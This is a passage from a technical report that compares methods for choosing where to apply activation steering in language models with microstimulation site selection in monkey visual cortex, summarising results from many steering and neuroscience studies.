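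To run a sweep, a researcher computes a steering vector at every layer from one set of prompts, then adds each vector at its own layer while the model responds to a second set. The researcher chooses the layer that produces the best responses. That layer's score slightly overstates its effect, because picking the highest of many scores favors layers that did well partly by chance, so a careful researcher measures the final effect on a third set of prompts.

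Turner and colleagues added a steering vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL, one layer at a time. Each time, they generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" and counted the wedding-related words. The vector worked at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6, and became less effective after that. At layer 6, over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

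A sweep requires no theory about what each layer does, but it takes a lot of compute. The researcher has to try several strengths at each layer, because the best strength can differ between layers. With 80 layers, 7 strengths and 50 prompts, the model must write 28,000 responses. Sweeping over sets of layers is impractical, since there are 82,160 ways to choose three layers from 80.

Researchers who use a sweep also assume that one layer will suit every prompt. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) supports this for whole datasets. In Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat, the best layer was nearly the same for many behaviors. A separate sweep on the datasets where steering worked worst gave the same layer, so a poor choice of layer did not cause the failures.

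*Where to Steer* (2026) looked at individual prompts in the same two models. The best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen. Steering at each prompt's best layer instead increased the effect by an average of 55%. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a layer can be the best on average in every dataset and still not be the best one for many prompts. The 55% is an upper bound, since it comes from trying every layer on each prompt and keeping the best result.

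### Scoring layers by how well they separate two classes

*LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) scores layers using the activations that researchers already record to compute the steering vector, so it doesn't need to steer the model to score them.

Suppose there are $N$ pairs of texts, and one text in each pair shows the behavior while the other does not. At layer $\ell$, let $\delta_\ell^i$ be the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, and let the steering vector $v_\ell$ be the average of these differences. The layer's score is

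$$S_\ell = D_\ell + C_\ell, \qquad D_\ell = \frac{B_\ell}{B_\ell + W_\ell}, \qquad C_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\delta_\ell^i, v_\ell)$$

$D_\ell$ measures how well the layer separates the two classes along the steering vector. $B_\ell$ is the variance between the two class averages and $W_\ell$ is the variance within the classes. If the averages lie at +1 and −1 and each class has a variance of 1, then $B_\ell = W_\ell = 1$ and $D_\ell = 0.5$. If the variance within each class rises to 4, the classes overlap more and $D_\ell$ falls to 0.2.

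$C_\ell$ measures how consistently the pairs differ in the same direction. It is 1 if the directions are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When $C_\ell$ is high, a single vector summarizes the differences well. The researcher then steers at the layers with the highest total scores.

Newsome and colleagues chose MT sites by a similar rule. Clear tuning for direction corresponds to a high $D_\ell$. A preferred direction that stays constant along the electrode's path is loosely like a high $C_\ell$, although $C_\ell$ measures agreement among pairs of texts rather than among neighboring neurons.

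To see how much such a score helps, we need to compare it with choosing layers at random. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, did this for five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model toward six personas, such as a conscientious one, and measured the probability that it gave the answer fitting the persona to a yes-or-no question. Without steering, this probability was 75.3% on average. The averages with steering were:

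| How the layers were chosen | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.6% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Separation only ($D_\ell$) | 76.5% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| LayerNavigator ($D_\ell + C_\ell$) | 77.7% | 79.9% | 78.9% |
| TopoSteer | 78.0% | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| TopoSteer, directions only | 79.2% | 83.1% | 82.2% |

In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, LayerNavigator beat random layer choice in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and number of layers, but only by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Choosing layers by separation alone was no better than choosing them at random. Nguyen and colleagues ran the comparison to support a rival method and used the same steering strength throughout, so LayerNavigator might do better if the strength were tuned.

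The poor result for $D_\ell$ conflicts with *Predictable Steering*, in which Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues found that a measure called $d'$ reliably identifies the best layer. $d'$ is usually defined as the distance between the two class averages divided by the standard deviation within the classes. With classes of equal size, $D = d'^2/(d'^2 + 4)$, so $D$ and $d'$ rank layers in the same order on the same data. The disagreement therefore probably comes from differences in the models, behaviors or steering settings rather than in the measure.

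TopoSteer's own score is the total length of the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the differences $\delta_\ell^i$. More varied pairs raise this score and lower $D_\ell$. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the two scores can rank layers in opposite orders, but the proof doesn't show which order is better for steering. For the last row of the table, they first scaled all the differences to the same length, so that only their directions counted. The large advantage in that row comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5-3B. Without that model, this version beats LayerNavigator by less than one point for each number of layers.

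Nguyen and colleagues also tested W2S-Multi, which uses trial runs at many layers on practice prompts to learn which layers suit which prompt. Averaged over one, two and three layers, W2S-Multi reached 81.3%, standard TopoSteer 78.9% and the directions-only version of TopoSteer 81.5%. W2S-Multi did better than the directions-only version on four of the five models, but the result on Qwen2.5-3B raised the directions-only average to about the same level. W2S-Multi took 15.9 minutes for all six personas and standard TopoSteer took 8.4, so avoiding trial runs saves only a few minutes for models of this size.

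Scores computed from recordings can also depend on the wording of the texts. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) replaced words with synonyms or altered their spelling while keeping the meaning, then ran LayerNavigator again. Its top-ranked layer moved by up to 17 positions. This is a worst case, since they used attack methods that search for damaging changes, but a stable property of the model should not depend so much on wording.

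### Ranking attention heads with REAL

Researchers can also use probes to choose attention heads. A 2023 method called inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a linear probe on each head, then steers the heads whose probes most accurately separate true answers from false ones. A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary between two classes, so ITI misses heads where separating true from false answers takes a curved boundary.

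Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, replaced the probe with a more flexible classifier. For truthfulness, their procedure has five steps:

1. For each head, train a small network that compresses the activation into a short sequence of codes from a fixed list, and then reconstructs the activation from the codes. The training also pulls the codes for answers of the same class together and pushes the classes apart.
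2. Train two small sequence models on these codes. One learns the probability $p_+$ of each sequence among true answers, and the other learns its probability $p_-$ among false answers.
3. For each answer $x$ in a validation set, compute $r(x) = \log p_+(x) - \log p_-(x)$.
4. Give the head a score $s$, equal to the probability that a random true answer has a higher $r$ than a random false one. A useless head scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.
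5. Keep the heads with the highest scores and add $\epsilon\,(s/s_{\max})\,v$ to each, where $v$ is that head's steering vector, $\epsilon$ is the overall strength and $s_{\max}$ is the highest score of any head.

This method takes much more work than LayerNavigator. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so the method needs 1,024 small compressing networks and 2,048 small sequence models. With only 82 validation questions for truthfulness, some heads are likely to score well by luck.

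Across the eight Llama and Qwen models they tested, Zhan and colleagues improved truthfulness by an average of 20% relative to ITI, and by 81.5% in the best case. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 48 heads with the highest REAL scores overlapped very little with the 48 chosen by ITI. Some of the gain may come from the weights in step 5 rather than the choice of heads, but the weights can't vary much, because even a head with a score of 0.5 would get at least half of the largest push.

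### Patching one component at a time

LayerNavigator and REAL both work from recordings, so they may pick a site where activations differ between two kinds of text but have no influence on the answer. Patching tests the influence directly. With the earlier pair of sentences about the capitals of France and Italy, a researcher patches one component $s$ at a time from the Italian run into the French one and computes

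$$E_s = \log\frac{P_s(\text{Rome})}{P_s(\text{Paris})} - \log\frac{P(\text{Rome})}{P(\text{Paris})}$$

where $P_s$ is a probability with component $s$ patched and $P$ is a probability in the unmodified run. Suppose the unmodified model gives Paris 90% and Rome 1%, so the log ratio is −4.5. If patching one head changes these to 30% and 40%, the log ratio becomes +0.3 and the head scores 4.8. If the Italian sentence gives the opposite of the original probabilities, the full change from one sentence to the other is 9.0. Patching this head would then account for about half of it.

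The procedure needs two prompts that line up token by token, and a separate run for every component. It also tests components one at a time. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough to produce "Paris", patching just one leaves the answer unchanged, so both get low scores.

An approximation called attribution patching takes less compute. It uses the gradient of the log ratio, which measures how the log ratio would respond to a tiny change in each activation. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the Italian and French activations estimates $E_s$ for all components at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the change, and it is less accurate in the first and last layers.

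### Generative Causal Mediation

*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) looks for the attention heads that make a model write in verse. It scores each head by its effect on the probability of a whole response, because a poem, unlike a factual answer such as "Rome", can't be identified by a single token.

They began with 50 pairs of prompts, each pair consisting of one question with the instruction to respond in prose or in verse. The model answered both, which gave a prose response $r_{\text{prose}}$ and a verse response $r_{\text{verse}}$ of up to about 128 tokens. They then ran the prose prompt $p_{\text{prose}}$ again, replaced the activation of one head $Z$ with its value $z_{\text{verse}}$ from the verse run, and computed the head's indirect effect:

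$$\mathrm{IE}(Z) = \log \pi(r_{\text{verse}} \mid p_{\text{prose}}, Z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}) - \log \pi(r_{\text{prose}} \mid p_{\text{prose}}, Z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the given response. Its logarithm is a sum over all the response's tokens, so a head can score highly by making every line slightly more poetic. The formula omits the comparison with the unmodified run because that value is the same for every head and wouldn't change the ranking. Qwen1.5-14B has 1,600 heads, so scoring them all on 50 pairs requires evaluating 160,000 responses. Attribution patching avoids most of this computation.

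In the sycophancy task, a user presents a haiku, says either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asks for a critique. The models were more critical when the user said they hated it, and the researchers looked for heads that would make the models just as critical when the user said they loved it.

After ranking the heads, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered with the top 1% to 10%, 50% or 100% of them at ten different strengths. Another language model judged the responses, and a response counted as a success only if it got full marks for the intended behavior, for fluency and for relevance. These are the success rates when they added the average difference between the two prompts' activations to each head, averaged over all 120 combinations of strength and number of heads:

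| Task | Model | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Linear probes (ITI) | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | Qwen1.5-14B | 28% | 30% | 17% | 17% |
| | OLMo-2-13B | 34% | 36% | 12% | 11% |
| | SOLAR-10.7B | 46% | 46% | 15% | 13% |
| Less sycophancy | Qwen1.5-14B | 78% | 80% | 66% | 64% |
| | OLMo-2-13B | 70% | 69% | 64% | 53% |
| | SOLAR-10.7B | 79% | 78% | 71% | 60% |

Patching was much better than probing for choosing heads in the verse task, where probing hardly beat random choice. The choice of heads mattered less for sycophancy. Steering a random 3% of heads at a suitable strength could reduce sycophancy on all 50 prompts. Approximate patching did as well as full patching on both tasks.

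The best heads also depend on how the researcher changes them. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried overwriting each head's activation with its average on verse prompts, instead of adding a difference. The heads chosen by probes then did better at producing verse in Qwen (45% against 20%) and SOLAR (33% against 13%). When they trained the change at each head to produce the desired responses, the choice of heads mattered less, perhaps because training can make up for a poor location.

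Another version scored each head by setting its output to zero. Averaged over all models, tasks and steering methods, it did no better than random choice (26% against 27%), while patching reached 40%. Zeroing a head tests whether the model relies on it to favor prose over verse, not whether the head can turn prose into verse.

Success rates were much higher with the best settings. Adding the average difference to 8% or 9% of heads produced verse on 94% to 96% of the prompts, and adding it to 1% to 6% was enough to reduce sycophancy on all of them. But the researchers chose these settings on the same 50 prompts they had used to rank the heads and compute the vectors. On other datasets, the success rate was only 20% to 80% for verse and 10% to 30% for sycophancy. The change of task may explain part of the drop, since the new sycophancy prompts were about experts' opinions instead of haiku.

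### Where the effective layers are

Researchers, including Turner and colleagues, often say that steering works best in the middle layers, even though Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked best an eighth of the way through the model. Several later studies allow a comparison. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) steered the emotion expressed by three models that handle other kinds of input as well as text. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) changed selected neurons in a 36-layer model to make its answers more accurate. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied how models recover from steering partway through a response.

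| Source | Model | Behavior | Effective layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | Mentioning weddings | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* | Llama-3.3-70B | Recovering from steering | 33 of 80 | 41% |
| *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* | Gemma-2-27B | Recovering from steering | 22 of 46 | 48% |
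| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Conscientiousness | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* | A 36-layer model | Accurate answers | 18 of 36 | 50% |
| *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* | Three models | Emotion | Best layer in each | 48–74% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Conscientiousness | 33–35 of 36 | 92–97% |

Most of these layers lie between 40% and 75% of the way through the model, but some fall far outside that range. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering at layers 33 to 35 gave the conscientious answer with 85% probability, compared with 52% at layers 21 to 23, which LayerNavigator chose. In Llama-3-8B, the same trait responded to steering near the middle, so the best depth for a behavior can differ between models. These tests used yes-or-no questions, so they do not show whether steering so close to the output would also change longer text.

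*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the best depth also varies within a model, depending strongly on the concept, and that testing every concept at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when it would have worked well at another. Middle layers seem best partly because of which layers researchers test. Turner and colleagues usually searched only layers 6 to 24, and the Gemma study had ready-made steering directions for just three layers.

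### Why researchers often choose the middle

The usual argument for intervening at a middle layer is that the concept must already be present in the activations to yield a useful vector, and enough layers must remain for the model to act on the change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used this reasoning to choose a layer in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. When users made mildly unkind requests, the model sometimes asked a clarifying question instead of complying. A probe on the prompt's last token predicted the type of response with 63% accuracy at layer 0, 74% at layer 20, and between 83% and 87% from layer 36 to layer 76.

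*From Behavior to Mechanism* steered at layer 40, where accuracy had already leveled off and half the network's layers remained. The model asked a clarifying question in 40% of cases without steering, and in 0% to 86% with steering, depending on the vector's strength and sign. This shows that layer 40 works well, but the study didn't steer at any other layer, so we can't tell whether it works better than layer 20 or 60.

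*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* turned the argument into a rule and tested it. The rule predicts that steering will work once probe accuracy passes a threshold, provided that more than a minimum number of layers remain. For Qwen2.5-Omni, a threshold of 54% correctly predicted that steering would work best at layer 20. However, the minimum was set to zero, so this result did not test whether the number of remaining layers matters. In a second model, MiniCPM, a probe could read the emotion many layers before steering could change it, so the rule predicted a peak around layer 10 when the real peak was at layer 19.

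Leaving more layers after the intervention can also be a disadvantage. In Llama-3.3-70B, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* used layer 33 instead of layer 50 because steering there led to clearer cases of the model correcting itself. The suggested explanation is that an earlier change leaves the model more computation in which to detect and undo it. For the same reason, a researcher who wants the steering to last might prefer a later layer.

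### How much of a vector's effect comes from earlier layers?

In 2023, Turner and colleagues tested whether a steering vector's effect depends on computation in earlier layers. They had made GPT-2-XL write angrier text by taking the difference between its layer-20 activations on "Anger" and "Calm" and adding ten times that difference at the same layer. If the vector did no more than insert the word "Anger" into the prompt, the words' embeddings, which are the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer, should work just as well.

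They therefore took the difference between the two embeddings, multiplied it by ten, and added it at layer 20. The text became hardly any angrier. When they took the difference just before layer 2 instead, the effect was larger but erratic. Some continuations contained insults and others contained compliments. The difference from layer 20 still worked best. They concluded that the early layers add much of what makes the vector effective, and that even the first two layers contribute substantially.

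The test did not control for the size of the vectors. Activations in GPT-2-XL grow with depth, with a large jump between layers 0 and 2, so ten times the embedding difference is probably a much smaller push than ten times the difference at layer 20. The embedding difference may have failed partly for that reason. Scaling all three vectors to the same length would have shown how much size mattered. Turner and colleagues also judged the results by reading samples rather than by measuring anger across many continuations.

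However, their layer sweep supports the same conclusion. The wedding vector worked when they added it at the first layer, where all the later layers could process it. An early vector can therefore be effective if later layers process it, but without that processing it may have little effect on the layers after layer 20, which normally receive more processed activations. This is why most researchers add a vector at the layer they took it from.

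### One layer or several?

Steering at several layers can have a larger effect than steering at one. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, LayerNavigator's average rose from 77.7% with one layer to 79.9% with two, then fell to 78.9% with three. But a vector added to the residual stream stays there unless later layers remove it, so adding similar vectors at three layers can give up to three times the total push. Nguyen and colleagues used the same strength at every layer whether they steered one or three, so their results can't show whether spreading out the intervention is better than making it stronger at one layer.

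*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* shows that the choice of layers can determine whether steering raises or lowers accuracy. Changing neurons in layer 18 alone raised accuracy by 1.17 percentage points in validation, the largest gain from any single layer. Of the 36 layers, 21 helped when changed alone, and changing these 21 together raised accuracy from 31.56% to 32.92%, a gain of 1.36 points. If the two gains are comparable, the other 20 layers added only about 0.2 points to the gain from layer 18. Changing all 36 layers reduced accuracy to 29.41%.

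Steering at one layer also changes the activations at all later ones, so scores from the unmodified model may no longer apply. Nguyen and colleagues tried adding one layer at a time and recalculating the scores and vectors after each addition. This changed LayerNavigator's average by less than half a point, so the extra work seems to bring little benefit when steering at two or three layers.

*Selective Steering* (2026) recommends intervening only at layers where the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction. These layers tend to be in the middle or later part of a model. The paper attributes earlier failures, such as small models producing nonsense, to researchers applying the same change at every layer. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a single head or layer is too coarse a target, because its activations mix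 helpful features with irrelevant and harmful ones.

But Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that precise selection isn't always necessary. On some models and tasks, adding the vectors to every attention head in every layer at a strength of 1 worked about as well as steering a few selected heads more strongly. Steering every head also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only slightly. Steering the smallest sets of selected heads tended to lower them the most, possibly because a few heads must be steered much more strongly to produce the same change in behavior. Steering every head sometimes made responses less fluent or less relevant, and the researchers expect selection to matter more for narrower concepts or for controlling several at once.

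## Is the site that carries the most information the best place to intervene?

The site that carries the most information is not necessarily the best place to intervene. Researchers in both fields tend to pick sites where activity clearly distinguishes the alternatives they care about, because they expect that changing this activity will change behavior. Among MT sites strongly tuned to the direction of motion, current shifted monkeys' judgments of direction a great deal at some and not at all at many others. In two of three monkeys, much of the difference depended on the neurons' tuning to depth, which the animals did not have to judge.

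### Direction and depth in MT

Most MT neurons are tuned to binocular disparity as well as direction of motion. Disparity is the small difference between an object's positions in the two eyes' images, which the brain uses to judge depth. Patches of MT with strong disparity tuning alternate with patches where that tuning is weak.

DeAngelis and Newsome stimulated 102 MT sites in three monkeys during the random-dot task, with a current of 20 µA. They accepted a site only if direction tuning was as strong as possible on their three-point scale along at least 300 micrometers of the electrode's path, and if the preferred direction varied by no more than 45° over that distance. Disparity tuning played no part in the choice. They did measure it, however, and then showed the dots at the depth that excited the neurons most. Their index of disparity tuning was

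$$\text{DTI} = \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - S}$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the responses at the best and worst disparities, and $S$ is the activity with no stimulus. The index is close to 0 if the neurons respond about equally at every depth. It is 1 if dots at the worst depth leave them no more active than a blank screen does.

The site with the 38.7% shift and the null site described at the start of this report both came from one monkey in this experiment. Their indices were 0.37 and 0.87. The same pattern held across that monkey's other sites and in a second monkey, but not in the third:

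| Judgment | Monkey | Sites | Correlation between disparity tuning and the current's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | S | 38 | −0.69 |
| Direction | T | 36 | −0.52 |
| Direction | R | 28 | −0.03 |
| Depth | T | 32 | +0.45 |

In monkeys S and T, current almost always biased direction judgments at sites with a disparity tuning index below 0.5, and did so much less often at sites above 0.5. Disparity tuning accounted for 48% of the variance in the effect in monkey S and 27% in monkey T. In 1990, Newsome and colleagues had found no significant effect at 32 of 62 sites. Disparity tuning may explain some of those results, since they had not measured it and had shown all their dots at a single depth.

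### Did the depth-tuned sites have a worse direction signal?

DeAngelis and Newsome found no sign that neurons with strong disparity tuning carried less information about direction, so this does not seem to explain why stimulating them did little. Sites with strong disparity tuning responded just as vigorously to the dots (a correlation of −0.09 between peak response and the index), and their preferred directions varied no more over the surrounding 400 micrometers (−0.05). The researchers did not have time to measure full direction-tuning curves at the stimulated sites, but in 571 separate recordings, the strength of direction tuning was almost unrelated to the strength of disparity tuning (0.09).

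The last row of the table is evidence against another possible explanation, that current excites neurons less well in the depth-tuned patches. When monkey T judged depth instead of direction, the current had its largest effects at sites with strong disparity tuning and little or no effect where that tuning was weak. So current in the depth-tuned patches could evidently influence behavior, but in this animal it influenced the depth judgment instead.

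One of the two remaining explanations is that the depth-tuned patches lack connections to the parts of the brain that decide about direction. DeAngelis and Newsome could not rule this out because nobody had traced the connections, but it would mean that monkey R's brain was wired differently from the other two monkeys' brains.

They preferred an explanation based on how each monkey had learned the task. During training, the dots had appeared at various depths. A neuron with weak disparity tuning signals direction well at all of them, whereas a neuron with strong disparity tuning is useful only when the dots are near its preferred depth. A monkey could do well by always relying on the weakly tuned neurons. It would lose little by ignoring the rest, because MT neurons share some of their noise, so averaging over more of them soon stops helping. Monkey R apparently used a wider set of neurons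 and switched among them as the depth of the dots changed.

A monkey that used more of the available signal should be better at the task. Monkey R had the lowest average threshold on trials without current, 16.1% coherence, compared with 21.5% for monkey S and 22.8% for monkey T. This fits the explanation, but it compares one animal with two others, and monkey R could have been better for many other reasons.

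Stimulating one site while varying the depth of the dots gives more direct evidence that the readout can change. At this site, which had moderate disparity tuning, the current produced a shift of 17% coherence when the dots were at the neurons' preferred depth. In the next block of trials, the researchers moved the dots to a different depth, and the same current had no effect. When they moved the dots back, the shift returned to 17%. The electrode had stayed in place, so the monkey most likely stopped relying on these neurons when the dots were away from their preferred depth.

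Few sites were this clear. Among the 65 sites where the current worked at one or both depths, those with stronger disparity tuning tended to show an effect that depended more on the depth of the dots, but the correlation was only 0.37. DeAngelis and Newsome tested each depth in a separate block, and the effect of stimulation often fades over time, which would have made the comparison between depths less reliable.

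### Information and weight

A simple model shows how two sites can carry the same information and yet have different effects. Suppose the log-odds of choosing "up" is a weighted sum of the firing rates $r_j$ at many sites:

$$Q = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

The information at site $j$ depends on how much its average firing rate differs between upward and downward motion, relative to its variability: $d'_j = \Delta\mu_j/\sigma_j$. If current adds $\Delta r$ spikes per second at that site alone, the log-odds change by $w_j\,\Delta r$, where $w_j$ is the weight the readout gives the site. Recording alone can measure $d'_j$ but not $w_j$.

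Two hypothetical sites each fire at 60 spikes per second for upward motion and 40 for downward, with a standard deviation of 10, so both have a $d'$ of 2. The first has a weight of 0.05 in the decision, and the second has a weight of zero. At zero coherence, adding 10 spikes per second to the first site raises the share of "up" choices from 50% to 62%. Adding the same amount to the second leaves the share at 50%.

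A good readout for the task gives more weight to sites that carry more information. When the noise at different sites is independent, the best weights are proportional to $\Delta\mu_j/\sigma_j^2$. But the best weights depend on all the conditions the animal has learned to handle, and an experimenter usually measures $d'$ in only one of them. Suppose the second site's rates differ by 20 spikes per second at its preferred depth but by only 2 at other depths. If it is tested only at its preferred depth, it looks as good as a site with a difference of 20 at every depth, but it is a much worse source for an animal that uses the same weights at all depths.

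When sites share noise, the information a site carries is an even weaker guide to its weight in the best readout. That readout can give no weight to an informative site that adds nothing to what other sites provide. It can also give weight to a site with no information of its own, if subtracting that site's activity cancels noise elsewhere.

### When the task needs a different signal

A site may also have high weight in one task and none in another that appears to need the same information. In *Cortical area MT and the perception of stereoscopic depth*, DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome (1998) had two monkeys judge whether a patch of dots was nearer or farther than the point they were looking at. The difference in depth was large, but the researchers made the task hard by scattering some of the dots at random depths. Stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' judgments in 43 of 65 experiments,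 and in all but one of those it moved them toward the depth the stimulated neurons preferred. The effect was larger at sites with stronger disparity tuning (a correlation of 0.44). Tuning was therefore a useful guide to where to stimulate in this task, though it explained only about a fifth of the variance in the effect.

*Linking neural representation to function in stereoscopic depth perception* (2006) compared this coarse task with a fine one, in which monkeys saw dots without scatter and had to detect very small differences in depth between two stimuli. Many individual MT neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance on the fine task. Yet stimulating MT did not affect performance on that task, while stimulating the same sites biased judgments in the coarse task, so poor electrode placement cannot explain the difference.

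The suggested reason is that the two tasks use different kinds of disparity. An object's absolute disparity is measured from the point where the eyes are looking, so it changes whenever they move to a nearer or farther point. Relative disparity is the difference between two objects' disparities, and stays the same when the gaze moves. Researchers think fine depth judgments rely on relative disparity. Recordings made with a display like the one in the fine task showed that MT neurons signal only absolute disparity. These neurons looked informative enough for the fine task because an observer could have solved it from absolute disparity as long as the monkey's gaze stayed still. The monkeys apparently used signals from elsewhere. One candidate is V4, another visual area, where stimulation does bias fine depth judgments, according to Cicmil and Krug.

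The same problem could affect probes in language models. If two properties tend to occur together in the researcher's texts, a probe may succeed by detecting one while the model uses the other.

### When weak tuning explains a weak effect

An experiment on the sense of heading looks at first like another case of unused information. Many neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), which lies next to MT, respond to the animal's direction of movement, using both the visual scene and vestibular signals from the balance organs of the inner ear. In *Causal Links between Dorsal Medial Superior Temporal Area Neurons and Multisensory Heading Perception*, Gu, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2012) seated monkeys on a platform that could move them forward and slightly to the left or right. On some trials the platform moved in front of a blank screen. On others it stayed still while a field of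 simulated stars streamed past. The monkey reported whether it was heading left or right of straight ahead. The researchers degraded the star display until the monkeys were about equally good at judging heading from the stars and from the platform's motion.

They stimulated 150 sites in two monkeys with currents that peaked at 20 µA. At 110 sites, the current shifted judgments of visual heading in the direction predicted by the neurons' tuning, and 70 of these shifts were significant. The average shifts were 0.89° in one monkey and 1.52° in the other. For vestibular headings, the averages were 0.08° and 0.06°, neither distinguishable from zero. Only 16 sites had a significant effect, and 7 of those shifts were in the predicted direction.

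The vestibular information at these sites, however, was poor. Activity was tuned to visual heading at 145 of the 150 sites, but to vestibular heading at only 59. The typical $d'$ for distinguishing headings on either side of straight ahead was 2.46 for the visual display and 0.49 for the moving platform. Neighboring neurons also had less similar tuning for vestibular heading. The correlation between tuning curves 100 micrometers apart was 0.29, compared with 0.82 for visual heading, so a current would have excited neurons with conflicting vestibular preferences.

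Across all conditions, sites with a higher $d'$ had larger shifts (correlation 0.41). Gu and colleagues found no evidence that this relation differed between visual and vestibular trials, although trial type had some effect beyond what $d'$ explained. When they silenced much of MSTd with a drug, the monkeys became worse at judging both kinds of heading, especially visual headings. The area therefore contributes to vestibular judgments, and tuning reasonably explains why the current did not reveal this.

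A standard transformer has no direct equivalent of this kind of null site, because a steering vector can change any combination of activation entries, whether or not neighboring entries represent similar things.

### Mixed tuning is not always a problem

*Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex for roll perception* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that current at MSTd sites tuned to more than one property can influence two different judgments, although the results from MT might suggest avoiding such sites. More than half of the recorded sites responded both to sideways movement and to roll (rotation around the line of sight). Monkeys chose among four answers: leftward, rightward, clockwise and counterclockwise.

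At one site, the neurons preferred clockwise roll and rightward movement. Applying current there biased the monkey toward "clockwise" when it judged roll and toward "rightward" when it judged sideways movement. Across sites, the typical shift in both judgments was in the direction predicted from the neurons' tuning, whether the differences were coarse or fine. Later stages of processing can therefore extract either signal from neurons that carry both.

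Unlike the monkeys in the MT experiment, these monkeys needed both properties to earn their rewards. In the MT task, depth never helped the monkey choose an answer; it only determined whether a given neuron was a dependable source. This contrast is consistent with DeAngelis and Newsome's emphasis on task strategy, though the two studies also differed in brain area and in the animals used.

### Faces and gloss

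Inferior temporal cortex, a later region of the visual system, contains neurons that respond to complex properties such as whether an image shows a face. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) stimulated face-selective sites there while monkeys judged whether images showed faces. Each stimulation occurred in one of three time windows. At 19 of 31 sites (61%), stimulation shifted choices toward "face" in at least one window. Each site had three chances to reach significance, but at the usual 5% threshold, only about two sites would show such a shift by chance.

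Tuning was a poorer guide to where to stimulate for gloss. Baba, Nishio and Komatsu (2021), in *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons in the Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, had two monkeys judge whether an object looked more or less glossy than a reference sphere. They recorded from each electrode track before stimulating it at 35 µA. The current significantly shifted judgments in 11 of 53 sessions, toward "glossier" in 8 and toward "less glossy" in 3.

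Gloss-selective activity was a good guide to the general region but not to the exact site. Most of this activity increased with gloss, and most of the shifts caused by stimulation were toward glossier judgments. But the researchers found both neurons that preferred glossy objects and a shift toward "glossier" at only one location. At some other locations with such neurons, the current had no detectable effect, and at one it made the monkey judge objects as less glossy. The sites that produced "glossier" judgments tended to lie slightly in front of the gloss-selective neurons.

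Baba and colleagues suggest that the current mainly excited nerve fibers passing the electrode, some of which may lead to a gloss-related region farther forward. In support of this, a drug that silences cell bodies had no effect at a site where current had affected judgments but no gloss-selective neurons were present. Only 16 of 270 recordings met the criteria for gloss-selective activity. In MT or in a dense patch of face-selective neurons, a current that spreads along fibers will often still reach neurons with the right tuning. But where such neurons are rare, a small mismatch between the recorded and stimulated neurons can make tuning nearly useless for choosing an exact site.

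### Using a network to choose electrodes

If tuning is an incomplete guide, a researcher could instead simulate the whole path from current to choice and stimulate where the simulation predicts the largest effect. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* describes an attempt to do this in inferior temporal cortex, using the network mentioned earlier that includes a simulated sheet of cortex.

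The researchers first recorded how each monkey's implanted electrodes responded to 4,000 images. They then ran the same images through the network and tried many positions for a simulated grid of electrodes on its sheet. They kept the position where the simulated responses best matched the real ones, which paired every electrode in the brain with a site in the network.

For each site, the researchers then generated sequences of seven images designed to change that site's response step by step while leaving the other sites' responses alone. The monkeys saw an image from a sequence and chose which of the two end images it resembled more. The network made the same choice by comparing its internal responses to the three images. The researchers added simulated current to the network to predict how far stimulating each site would shift the choices, then tried the most promising combinations of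 site and images in the monkeys.

They ran the experiment twice, with different outcomes:

| | Monkeys | Correlation between predicted and actual shifts | Average shift in the intended direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Two | 0.58 and 0.53 | Not significant |
| Experiment 2 | One | 0.09, not significant | Significant (p = 0.043) |

A good method for choosing sites should predict which sites work best and produce an overall shift, but neither experiment showed both. The researchers could not run more tests before the electrodes' signals deteriorated, and they had no comparison with randomly chosen sites and images. That comparison is essential because the shift in the second experiment might have occurred without the network's guidance.

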